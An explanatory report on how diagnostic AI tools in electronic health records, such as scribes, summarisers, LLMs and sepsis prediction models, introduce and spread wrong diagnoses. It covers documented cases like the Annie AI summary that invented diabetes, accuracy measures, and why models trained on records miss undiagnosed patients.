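# Diagnostic AI and medical records: how wrong diagnoses arise, spread between clinicians and are detected

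## What does diagnostic AI do with medical records, and where does a diagnosis go next?

Diagnostic AI is software that helps clinicians work out what is wrong with a patient, or estimates which patients are about to become seriously ill. Much of it works on the electronic health record, the shared digital file of a patient's notes, test results, diagnoses, codes and orders. Some of this software only reads the record, but some also writes in it, and other doctors, nurses, billing staff and programs then read what it wrote. A wrong diagnosis can so spread well beyond the consultation where it arose.

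Clinicians misdiagnosed patients long before they had diagnostic AI. *Primer 2*, a 2025 introduction to diagnostic safety from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), counts missed, delayed and incorrect diagnoses as diagnostic errors, and repeats an estimate that they affect everyone at some point in life. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which leads US federal research on the subject, says diagnostic errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. The Washington State Hospital Association (WSHA) cites AHRQ's estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year.

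These numbers measure the burden of wrong diagnoses, not the share of patients or visits in which the diagnosis is wrong. That share is hard to measure because someone has to find the errors first. According to UCSF, reviewing charts one at a time detects errors but takes too much labour for large-scale measurement. Analysts can also search large databases for pairs of events that suggest a missed diagnosis, such as a visit for dizziness and a later stroke, though this may undercount errors. Any claim that an AI system errs more or less often than doctors therefore depends on how the doctors' errors were counted.

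Medical records also contain mistakes. The National Academies' *Diagnosis in the Era of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an account of a workshop, cites a 2020 survey in which 21% of patients said they had found a mistake in their notes. Of those, 44% called the mistake serious, or about 9% of all respondents.

### Three kinds of system

A predictive model computes a risk score for one condition from data in the record. A typical target is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers use past patients' records to fit a formula that links data such as age, pulse and blood results to the recorded diagnosis or outcome. Each new condition needs its own data and training. In the hospital, the model recalculates the score as new data come in, and an alert appears automatically when the score passes a set threshold. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and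 Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of US hospitals with predictive models had some from the company that supplied their record system, while about half had built some themselves.

A large language model (LLM) reads and writes text. It takes a clinician's description of a case, or notes passed on by the record software, and returns a differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. The same model can do this for gout or lymphoma without retraining. At the National Academies workshop, Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, described a patient who died after his team treated an infection of the heart valves as the main illness. Rodman later gave the signs, the symptoms and his own summary of the case to the LLM GPT-4. Its first suggestion was *M. bovis*,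 a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium and the actual cause of death. This is one case, picked in hindsight, and the model had a doctor's summary to work from, but it shows what clinicians hope to get from these models.

Unlike predictive models, which learn from what happened to patients, many of the LLMs that clinicians use learned mainly from general text, such as web pages and books, with medical writing as a small part of it. ECRI's *Examining the greatest health technology threats of 2026* warns that chatbots of this type are neither designed nor regulated for healthcare. Business Standard's *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* reports that the publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries and found that 49% used AI at work. Of those users, 56% turned to general tools such as ChatGPT frequently or always, and 34% to tools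 made for clinical work.

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note or letter, which the clinician is supposed to review and sign. Summarisers do a similar job on existing notes. Both usually use an LLM, and both can change a diagnosis, which is easy to overlook because nobody asks them for one. For example, if a doctor says "this could be cardiac" and the draft reads "cardiac chest pain", the draft has recorded a possibility as a finding. WSHA lists missing clinical information and inadequate review by clinicians among the risks of scribes.

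### How many hospitals and physicians use them

Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed survey answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. After weighting the answers to represent the country, they estimated that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI and 77% used generative AI, which includes LLMs and AI scribes. An earlier survey found that 32% used generative AI in 2024. The paper reports the share using predictive models as 69% in its table and 66% in its text. Chang and colleagues reported 71% for 2024, but they left out hospitals that answered "don't know", which Richwine and colleagues counted as non-users, so the lower figures for 2025 don't show a decline.

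Scribes account for much of the jump. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic, the country's largest record system, had adopted one by June 2025. This figure may be somewhat high, because it includes hospitals whose parent health system was still installing the tool.

Estimates of AI use among clinicians depend a good deal on what the survey asks. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians reported at least one use of AI in their own practice. The headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, while 28% used it to summarise charts. HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*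 (2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey of 1,007 US clinicians, in which 89% had used AI for work in the past year. One in five had received formal training. Among the primary care doctors, 76% used AI to look up symptoms or conditions and 47% to summarise or retrieve information from records.

Usage logs avoid the problem of wording. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Diagnosis made up 13.9% of physicians' queries. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* gives an average of 39.5 queries per user in the last month of the study, which works out to roughly four million diagnostic questions that month. About 70% of surgeons' queries were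 about topics outside surgery, where a surgeon is presumably less able to spot a wrong answer. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, though the company did not fund it.

In *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, the nonprofit safety organisation ECRI ranked AI in diagnosis first among its ten patient safety concerns for 2026. Its reason was that clinicians may rely too heavily on tools that perform poorly at open-ended diagnostic reasoning and can give wrong answers that look authoritative. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats* reports that ECRI cited physicians' growing use of AI and studies in which models missed critical conditions and clinicians became less vigilant.

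### The path of one diagnosis

*Understanding the AI Wave*, a briefing for AHRQ by Biro and Salvador, describes a hypothetical patient who meets AI at every step of his care. A smartwatch warns the 30-year-old man of a possible irregular heartbeat, and a chatbot advises him to contact a cardiologist. His doctor answers his message with an AI-generated reply, then reads an AI summary of his history, which flags that he used to smoke. An AI scribe records the visit. Based on the information AI has compiled, the doctor recommends a CT scan. Another program finds scarring in the heart on the scan, and an LLM helps the doctor compare treatments. AI produces the discharge summary and, days later, the follow-up call. Biro and Salvador grant that no single patient may meet all of this in one hospital, but similar products are already on sale and many are in broad use.

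If the summary got the patient's smoking history wrong, asking the patient would reveal the error, but a doctor who has just read the summary has less reason to ask.

The same thing happens on a more ordinary route through a hospital. A hypothetical 62-year-old man comes to the emergency department short of breath, with a sharp pain in his side and a slight fever. He has a blood clot in the lung, but the diagnosis in his record will be pneumonia.

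A triage nurse measures his pulse, temperature and oxygen level, types "cough and fever" as the complaint and assigns a level of urgency. The emergency physician reads the complaint before seeing him. Physicians repeat a pulse or temperature measurement when it matters, but they seldom recheck the wording of the complaint, which here already suggests an infection.

An AI scribe drafts the emergency note during the examination. 73% of the hospitals that Richwine and colleagues surveyed use AI for this. The man mentions a long flight the week before, which is a risk factor for clots. The draft leaves out the flight, and the physician, who has other patients waiting, signs it without noticing. The team that admits him to the ward reads the note and will not normally compare it with what he said.

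The physician then asks an LLM for a differential diagnosis. The model has only the note, which doesn't mention the flight, so it ranks pneumonia first and a clot further down. That ranking is reasonable given the facts in the note. The physician considers the conditions on the list and is less likely to wonder which facts the model never received. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking, makes this even less likely.

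Based on the list, the physician orders a chest X-ray and antibiotics and gives "pneumonia" as the reason. The radiologist reads that reason together with the image. The pharmacist checks the dose, the allergies and the other drugs, and assumes the man has pneumonia. Nobody orders the scan that would show the clot, so no result contradicts the diagnosis.

On the ward, "pneumonia" goes on the problem list, the list of a patient's conditions that most readers open first. The entry is just that word and a date, so any doubt the emergency physician had stays in the note. Doctors from other specialties read the list, and predictive models may use it too (70% of hospitals use AI to predict how inpatients will fare). They rarely trace an entry back to the finding it rests on. Kenrick Cato of the University of Pennsylvania told the National Academies workshop that vendors build records for billing,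 reporting to regulators and documentation, not specifically to support diagnosis.

At handover, the next nurse learns that the man in bed 12 has pneumonia and is on his second day of antibiotics, and checks when the next dose is due. A third of hospitals now use AI to summarise charts for handover, and 26% use it when a patient moves to another place of care.

He feels a little better and goes home. A junior doctor writes the discharge letter from the notes or corrects a draft (34% of hospitals use AI to generate discharge summaries for patients), usually checking the drugs and appointments more closely than the diagnosis. A coder then turns the paperwork into a billing code, which AI helps suggest in 45% of hospitals. The coder checks that the doctors' text supports the code, and in this case it does. Insurers, researchers and the developers of the next predictive model read the code, often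 without the notes behind it.

Finally, the family doctor reads the letter and copies "pneumonia" into the practice's own record. Family doctors do not usually question a hospital's diagnosis, and the letter contains little information that would help them reassess it. If the man returns breathless a week later, his recent pneumonia will seem the obvious explanation. The diagnosis now appears in the orders, problem list, handover, letter, code and practice record, all based on one emergency note.

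Every step on this route existed before AI, and a tired physician could also have left out the flight. But software now drafts the text at several of these steps, and the people who approve it did not write it.

### Four measures of accuracy, and an example hospital

The usual measures of a predictive model assess different things, so a model can score very well on one and poorly on another. For example, a hospital might admit 1,000 patients a month, 20 of whom have the disease the model should detect.

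Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the system does not flag. At 90% specificity, it wrongly flags 98 of the other 980 and correctly leaves 882 unflagged.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
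|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The doctor who receives an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this patient has the disease. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have it. Here it is 16 out of 114, or 14%. Six alerts in seven are false, although a specificity of 90% sounds high, because the 10% applies to a group 49 times as large as the group of sick patients. In general, with prevalence as the share of all patients who have the disease:

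PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the hospital's numbers, this is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.098), which is again 14%. If 100 of the 1,000 patients had the disease instead of 20, the same model would give 80 true and 90 false alerts, and the PPV would be 47%. A model's PPV at a specialist centre full of very sick patients is therefore a poor guide to its PPV on a general ward.

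Staff can raise the threshold to get fewer false alerts, but the model would then miss more than 4 patients. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example hospital has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, and a model with an AUROC of 0.85 would score the patient with the disease higher in 16,660 of them. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence, so a vendor can truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.85 to a hospital where most of the alerts will be false.

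Any of these figures can shift while the software stays the same, because of drift, a change in patients, practice or data that alters how well a deployed system works.

They also work poorly for LLMs and scribes. A differential has no threshold, so testers mostly count how often the right diagnosis appears on the list. Rodman cited studies in which LLMs reached close to 89% on difficult cases, but that score doesn't measure how many of the other conditions on the list would have misled a doctor. For a scribe's note, the tester has to compare the text with the conversation, statement by statement, and check for omissions as well as errors.

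## Which false diagnoses have been traced to software in patients' records?

The best-documented case comes from a general practice in London. Nolan (2025) reconstructed it in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, a Fortune magazine article based on the patient's account, his records and answers from the NHS, the British health service. The practice used Annie, a tool from the UK company Anima Health that reads incoming letters and suggests a summary and diagnostic codes for the record.

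### The man who did not have diabetes

The patient, a healthy man in his mid-twenties, had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. An entry added to his record around the same time didn't mention tonsillitis. It listed chest pain and shortness of breath, caused by "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes since late 2024 and several drugs with their doses. The man had none of these symptoms or diseases, and other records that Nolan checked matched his account. The entry gave the sending hospital as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City, with an invented postcode.

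Nolan does not reproduce the hospital's letter, so it is unclear how much of it Annie could read. The address looks like filler from a sample document. One guess is that Annie made up a sample letter, perhaps because it received no readable text, rather than misreading the letter about tonsillitis. Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, and the practice explained only what happened afterwards.

Matthew Noble, a doctor who responded for the NHS, said that Annie only makes suggestions and that a person at the practice reviews every document before filing it. In this case the reviewer was a medical summariser, someone who condenses incoming letters for the record. Noble said the summariser spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. He called this a "one-off case of human error".

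That is probably a fair description of the last step, but the summariser's slip mattered only because the software had already filled in the entry. If the form had been blank, a distracted summariser would have left the letter unfiled, without adding a false diagnosis of diabetes to the record. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Someone would have to compare Annie's other summaries with the original letters to know whether the error was a "one-off", and Nolan's article mentions no such check.

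The false entry then had an effect outside the practice when the man received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, an annual check for people with diabetes. Nolan presumes that the summary led to the invitation. This seems right, because invitations normally go to everyone with the diagnosis on record, and no doctor rereads the notes first.

He opened the letter late one evening, worried briefly and decided it was an administrative error. The next day, at a blood test booked earlier for other reasons, the nurse asked him about his diabetes. He said he didn't have it, and when they went through his history together they found the AI summaries. He later requested his full record, and the case can be traced to the software only because the entry there included the words "generated by Annie AI".

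Nolan reports no wrong treatment. The man was unusually well placed to catch the error because he was young, healthy and sure that he had never had chest pain. If he had been older and had a few heart symptoms, he and the nurse might both have accepted the diagnosis.

Annie was registered in the UK as a Class I medical device, the low-risk category that also includes bandages. A clinician is supposed to review the output of software in this class before anything enters the record. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that the main problem with such tools is that they alter the original text. At the time, Anima was applying for the stricter Class 2a.

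### AI scribes in England

Annie worked on letters, but AI scribes have produced similar errors from consultations. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* in July 2026, after patients told its local branches that scribes were putting mistakes in their records. Its survey, which anyone could answer, collected 44 stories. In one, a patient who worked as a healthcare professional found a misdiagnosis in an AI summary and pointed it out. The service eventually corrected it and called it a typo. Healthwatch England doesn't name the disease or the product. Another patient found the letter from the clinic more accurate than some earlier ones.

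The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, published at the end of August, describes a more specific case, drawn from a Guardian report on Healthwatch England's warning. A patient was told they had demyelination, damage to the insulation around nerve fibres that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The test result had been "null demyelination", meaning none, but the scribe had dropped "null". Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* adds that the test was an MRI scan. This may be the same patient as in the "typo" story, since a clinic might describe a missing word as a typo.

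An AI scribe can lose a word at two points. Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record*, a July 2026 report by an Australian advocacy group, explains that one model transcribes the audio by predicting the most probable next word from the sound and the text so far. An LLM then turns the transcript into a note. The first model can mistranscribe an unusual phrase like "null demyelination", and the second can drop a word while condensing. Either way, the result is an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning and no grammar or spelling error to alert a doctor.

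The other English examples concern drugs. One scribe replaced a drug with another of a similar name, and another left out a consultant's advice that the patient have a migraine drug prescribed again. In a third note, the doctor appeared to advise staying on Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. The Prozac instruction doesn't fit The Next Web's claim that nobody in these cases was misled by a hallucinated fact, only by real sentences that came out slightly wrong. It also implies a diagnosis, because a doctor who later sees Prozac in the notes will probably assume that the patient has had depression or anxiety.

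### The wrong breast, the false epilepsy and a case with a name

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that an AI scribe in Australia had recorded cancer in the wrong breast and that another had wrongly recorded that a patient had epilepsy. Ynetnews, for example, cited both errors as findings of Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record*. But *Off the Record* had taken them from *AI scribes in practice* (2025), an article in which Avant, an Australian insurer of doctors, lists comments from people who attended its webinar on scribes.

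The whole account of the breast cancer case is one line: "Wrong side recorded by scribe for the breast cancer." It is unclear whether the doctor corrected the note before filing it. The epilepsy comment came from an attendee who had seen a letter that omitted the word "not", so a patient without epilepsy appeared to have it. The letter was marked "dictated not sighted", meaning that the sender had not read it before it went out. Avant had asked for errors by AI scribes, but the attendee didn't mention a scribe, and doctors marked letters this way long before AI scribes existed, so the missing word may have been an ordinary typing error.

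So these two examples are weaker evidence than the headlines made them seem, but other doctors recognise the errors they describe. Sean Stevens, a general practitioner (GP) in Perth who has used a scribe for three years and advises a company that makes one, told ABC News that mixing up left and right is "the classic". Other attendees at Avant's webinar reported a scribe that wrote "yes" to chest pain when the patient had answered no, and one that made up a whole neurological examination, probably from one or two findings that the doctor had mentioned. If the made-up findings are normal, the next doctor may use them to rule out a disease that nobody has looked for.

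The best-documented Australian case is that of Rebecca Green, whom Cockburn (2026) interviewed for ABC News in *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*. Green agreed to the use of an AI scribe at her first appointment with a urologist. After kidney stone surgery in March, she read the urologist's letter to her GP. According to the letter, she took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, which could explain earlier bleeding around her kidneys. Green says she has never taken them. The letter therefore gave a false possible cause for a real symptom, which might have led another doctor to stop looking for the actual cause. Green was also receiving workers' compensation at the time and feared that a mention of illegal drugs could affect her claim.

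Green complained, and the urologist apologised and corrected the letter. The urologist could not establish how the mushrooms got into it, and wrote only that the error seemed to have arisen in the "dictation or transcription process". There was no label like the one Annie left. A recording would have helped, but Digital Rights Watch found that most scribe companies, if not all, say they delete the audio as soon as the software has transcribed it. Deleting the audio protects privacy but removes the only evidence that could settle such a dispute.

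### Two older faults, and how they reached so many patients

Software was introducing errors into British medical records long before LLMs, and two of the older faults show how many patients a single mistake can affect.

The first case concerns QRISK2, a model that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. GPs use the score to help decide who should get preventive drugs such as statins. TPP had built QRISK2 into its record system, SystmOne. The two used different sets of disease codes, so TPP needed a table to match them. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some codes were missing from QRISK2 before TPP integrated it, and TPP's table then introduced more errors.

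The calculator can give the wrong score even when its formula is sound. Kidney disease raises the risk, but if its code has no match in the table, the calculator treats the patient as having healthy kidneys and the score comes out too low. The score comes out too high if the table wrongly matches a patient's harmless condition to kidney disease.

The fault arose only when software used the record directly. According to an NHS letter to GPs, published in the doctors' magazine Pulse, scores could be wrong if the calculator had filled in its own fields from the record or if a practice had used the scores to search for patients at risk. A GP who cleared the fields and entered everything by hand got the correct score. Pulse reported that scores as far back as 2009 could be affected and that TPP identified the errors only in April 2016.

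TPP estimated that 260,000 to 270,000 patients were affected, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Spread evenly over seven years, that is roughly 14 patients a year per practice, most with a score only slightly off, so it isn't surprising that GPs didn't notice. For most patients the difference was too small to change their treatment, and TPP expected that only a "handful" would need to see their GP again because the error had moved them across a treatment threshold. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk low.

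Later accounts have made the incident sound more serious. *The NHS's digital blind spot*, by Grimes and Oskrochi, cites the 270,000 as an example of IT systems that "have already harmed patients". But these are people whose scores may have been wrong, not people known to have been harmed. Grimes and Oskrochi disclose that they sell services that help organisations comply with safety rules for digital health.

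The second fault left letters out of patients' records. About 6,000 practices used Docman, a system that takes letters arriving by NHS email and files them in patients' records. In August 2018 Pulse reported that version 7 had failed to upload some letters at practices that had the transfer function turned on. NHS England had practices install an extra program to find the unfiled letters, then check them and assess the risk to patients. Pulse's *Some GP practices having to review ‘over 1,000’ records* found that some practices had no documents to check and a few had more than a thousand. Docman refused to give the magazine a total. Years later, an update meant to make message handling more reliable caused another filing problem. The supplier told Pulse that this affected a small number of practices.

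A missing letter can lead to a wrong diagnosis, just as a false letter can. If a hospital finds a cancer, or rules out the heart disease that a GP suspected, but its letter never reaches the patient's record, the GP continues with the old diagnosis. The GP sees no error on the screen to correct and may not know that a letter was due.

### The cases compared

| Case | Type of error | How far it travelled | Who found it | Known harm |
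|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annie, London | Invented symptoms, diseases and drugs | Practice record, then a screening invitation | Nurse and patient | Brief worry |
| "Null demyelination", England | Lost negative | At least as far as the patient | Apparently the patient | False news of nerve damage |
| Breast cancer, Australia | Wrong side | Unknown | Webinar attendee | None reported |
| Epilepsy, Australia | Lost negative, possibly not by AI | A letter | Webinar attendee | None reported |
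| Rebecca Green, Australia | Invented drug use as a possible cause of bleeding | Letter to her GP | Patient | Distress |
| QRISK2, England | Wrong risk scores from badly matched codes | Up to 270,000 patients since 2009 | Supplier | Few changes in treatment expected |
| Docman, England | Letters missing from the record | Unknown total, over 1,000 documents at some practices | Unclear; NHS England issued the alert | Unknown |

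In the Annie and Green cases, the patients noticed the error because they knew something that wasn't in the record. Neither needed medical training to do so. Such errors are much harder to notice for a doctor who has only the record, and most people who read a letter or a problem list have nothing else to check it against.

The two older faults spread widely because thousands of practices ran the same software. The Next Web counts 27 scribes in use in the English health service, and a weakness in a popular one, such as trouble with negatives or similar drug names, could likewise affect many notes.

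But QRISK2's mistakes were easier to trace than an LLM's, because the same codes always gave the same wrong score. Once TPP had found the fault, it could work out which patients to check, correct the table and recalculate. An LLM may summarise a hundred letters correctly and invent a heart condition in the next. Finding that error does little to help the practice locate any others, so someone may have to reread the letters. Until someone does, nobody can say whether the London entry was a one-off or part of a pattern.

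### Has anyone come to serious harm?

A search found no confirmed case of a patient who died or suffered lasting injury because of a wrong AI diagnosis in their record. There may well be cases that nobody has confirmed or made public.

The closest was a near miss in Nevada, listed as AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* in a public collection of AI failures. A nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson described how the hospital's AI system gave a sepsis alert for an elderly patient with a dialysis catheter. The emergency protocol for sepsis included intravenous fluids, which can be dangerous for someone whose kidneys cannot remove them. The nurse objected, and a doctor ordered a different treatment. The AI Incident Database notes that this happened "a few years" before Scientific American reported it in February 2026. The account rests on the nurse's memory, and the danger lay in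 the standard treatment, whether or not the patient had sepsis. (Sepsis models can also fail by missing patients, the main complaint about the one sold by Epic.)

Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* quotes Ontario officials as saying that there are no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians in the province who use scribes. This is mildly reassuring, since a frequent and obvious harm would probably have surfaced among so many doctors, though a rarer or less obvious one might not. To confirm such a harm, an investigator would have to show that the software wrote the false statement and that a clinician acted on it in a way that harmed the patient. Green's urologist could not show even that the software wrote the statement. Doctors also have some reason to keep quiet. OECD's *UK Doctors and NHS Face Legal Risks Over AI Errors in Healthcare* (2026) describes a warning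 from the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, that they could be liable for negligence when an AI tool's mistake harms a patient. The OECD entry concerns possible harm and identifies no injured patient.

### Why the known cases cannot give an error rate

It is tempting to look at a handful of cases among millions of notes and conclude that false diagnoses are very rare, or to read 44 worrying stories and conclude the opposite. Neither works, because a case becomes public only after several things have gone right. In simplified form:

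Public cases = notes written × share with a false diagnosis × chance that someone notices, suspects the software and speaks up

Suppose that scribes write a million notes and ten false diagnoses become public. If 1% of the notes contain a false diagnosis, there are 10,000 of them, and one in 1,000 has become public. If 0.01% do, there are 100, and one in ten has become public. The same ten public cases are therefore compatible with error rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

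The last factor is probably small, but nobody has measured it. Healthwatch England commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, and of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware of a scribe being used. Many of those appointments may not have involved one. But a patient who doesn't know about the scribe will assume the doctor made the error, and if they report it, will report it as the doctor's. Formal incident reporting has the same weakness, because someone first has to suspect the software.

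Some errors are also more likely to be discovered than others. A patient can easily tell that a record of diabetes or drug use is false, but usually can't tell that a plausible diagnosis of pneumonia should have been a blood clot. Convincing errors, which are more dangerous, are therefore underrepresented among the public cases.

In March 2025, a poll for Healthwatch England surveyed a representative sample of 1,800 adults, and Pharmacy Business reports that 23% had noticed inaccuracies or missing details in their medical records. The figure is a useful measure of how many people have ever noticed a problem, whatever the cause, but it leaves out errors that nobody noticed and doesn't separate those made by software from those made by people.

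Doctors' impressions vary too much to fill the gap. Stevens told Cockburn that his scribe now needs about one correction in every three or four transcriptions, down from several in each one three years ago. Another Australian GP told Digital Rights Watch that the notes from nearly all consultations needed changes. The two GPs may use different products or have different ideas of what needs correcting.

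Measuring how often software records a false diagnosis requires checking a known number of notes, including those that look fine, against what was said. Ontario's auditor general used this approach. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the audit reviewed tests on two simulated consultations, in which scribes approved by the province regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information. Two consultations are enough to show that the problem is common among these products, but far too few to estimate how often false diagnoses occur in practice.

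Thomas Draper and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in Primary Care*, counted errors per consultation. According to Digital Rights Watch's summary, the median number of omissions was between one and six, depending on the scribe, and no scribe produced error-free summaries. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors. Inventions and factual mistakes were rarer but more often clinically serious. Nearly all the cases reported in newspapers are inventions or reversals, so they don't represent the usual error, which is leaving out something the patient said.

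Digital Rights Watch says that scribes generally make more mistakes than doctors, citing three studies, including Draper's, while Healthwatch England considers it unclear. The comparison also depends on whether researchers count errors in the scribe's draft or in the note that the doctor signs. The London summariser's corrections would have made the scribe look more accurate if they had been saved, but the uncorrected version was filed, and a healthy man was invited to have his eyes checked for diabetes as a result.

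## Why can a model trained on records miss the patients who need it most?

A predictive model can go wrong even when the records contain no false entries. Developers train it to predict labels, which are recorded diagnoses or outcomes. Many labels exist only because a clinician noticed something and acted. A patient gets the label "sepsis" after somebody suspects an infection, orders tests, gives antibiotics or chooses a billing code. The label therefore depends on what staff do as well as on the patient's disease.

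The patients who most need a warning are those whose illness nobody has noticed. If nobody ever notices it, the training data lists them as patients without the disease.

Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and clinicians recognise 80 of them. A model that flags only those 80 has a measured sensitivity of 100%, although it finds no one the staff had missed. A second model flags the same 80 plus 15 of the missed patients. The 15 are not recorded as having sepsis, so they count as false alarms. The second model's measured sensitivity is also 100%, but its PPV is lower, so a developer comparing the two on these figures will choose the first.

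### Tests that nobody ordered

Doctors order many tests because something worries them, so an order carries information before the result is back. A blood test at three in the morning, for example, often means that the night staff are worried about a patient. *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of about 670,000 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order was itself associated with the patient's odds of survival. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

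Doctors who suspect sepsis usually order a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen, and blood cultures, which show whether bacteria are growing in the blood. A model trained on such records can learn to raise a patient's sepsis score when it finds these orders and lower it when it doesn't. If a doctor hasn't thought of sepsis, the patient has neither test and their record looks much like that of someone who is well, so the model can give them a low score even if they have sepsis.

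Label leakage occurs when a model relies on data that exist only because a clinician already suspects the disease. For example, a model that uses an antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis will often be right, so it looks accurate when tested on old records, but on the ward its alert comes after the doctor has started treatment.

### Codes written for payment

Developers often take their labels from billing codes, which are easy to extract from thousands of records. But coders choose codes to get the hospital paid, and coding habits differ between hospitals. A patient whose organs begin to fail because of pneumonia has sepsis, yet one hospital may code the stay as sepsis and another only as pneumonia. The second hospital's data then links low blood pressure and failing kidneys to a patient without sepsis, so a model trained on it learns to give those signs less weight. Similarly, training a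 blood clot model on the record of the man from the first section, whose clot was recorded as pneumonia, would lead it to give less weight to symptoms like his.

### Why asthma seemed to protect against pneumonia

A correct label can still mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler formula that adds up weighted risk factors. Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

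The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The records included the deaths that occurred with this treatment but could not show how many people with asthma would have died without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, but sending them to intensive care lowers this to 5%. Among other pneumonia patients, 10% die. A model trained on these outcomes will rate asthma patients at half the risk of the others. If the hospital then uses the score to decide who can go home, asthma patients will lose the intensive care that made their score low, and their risk of death will rise to 20% or more.

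The model correctly predicts how many patients die when doctors treat them as usual, but the hospital needs to know how many would die if it sent them home. Further testing on records from the same hospitals would not reveal the difference, because those patients received the same care. The researchers caught the error only because one method had produced a readable rule. The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and might have learned other dangerous ones that nobody could see, so the researchers preferred logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

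Treatment can hide risk in sepsis too. Most definitions require signs of organ failure. If a doctor gives antibiotics early enough to prevent it, the patient never meets the definition, and the early symptoms go into the data as harmless.

### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan

The best-studied predictive model in US hospitals is the sepsis model from Epic, which supplies medical record systems. Version 1 used logistic regression to turn data from the record, including antibiotic orders, into a score from 0 to 100. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it thoroughly.

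*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model at the University of Michigan's hospital, counting only scores from before the onset of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model gave an alert in 6,971 of the 38,455 hospitalisations, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis.

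That leaves 843 hospitalisations in which the model correctly warned of sepsis. Its sensitivity was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%, and its PPV was 843 out of 6,971, or 12%. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

Many of the 843 patients were already getting antibiotics in good time. The model identified only 183 who were not, and an alert could have mattered most for them. They made up 7% of the patients with sepsis and one in 38 of the patients with an alert.

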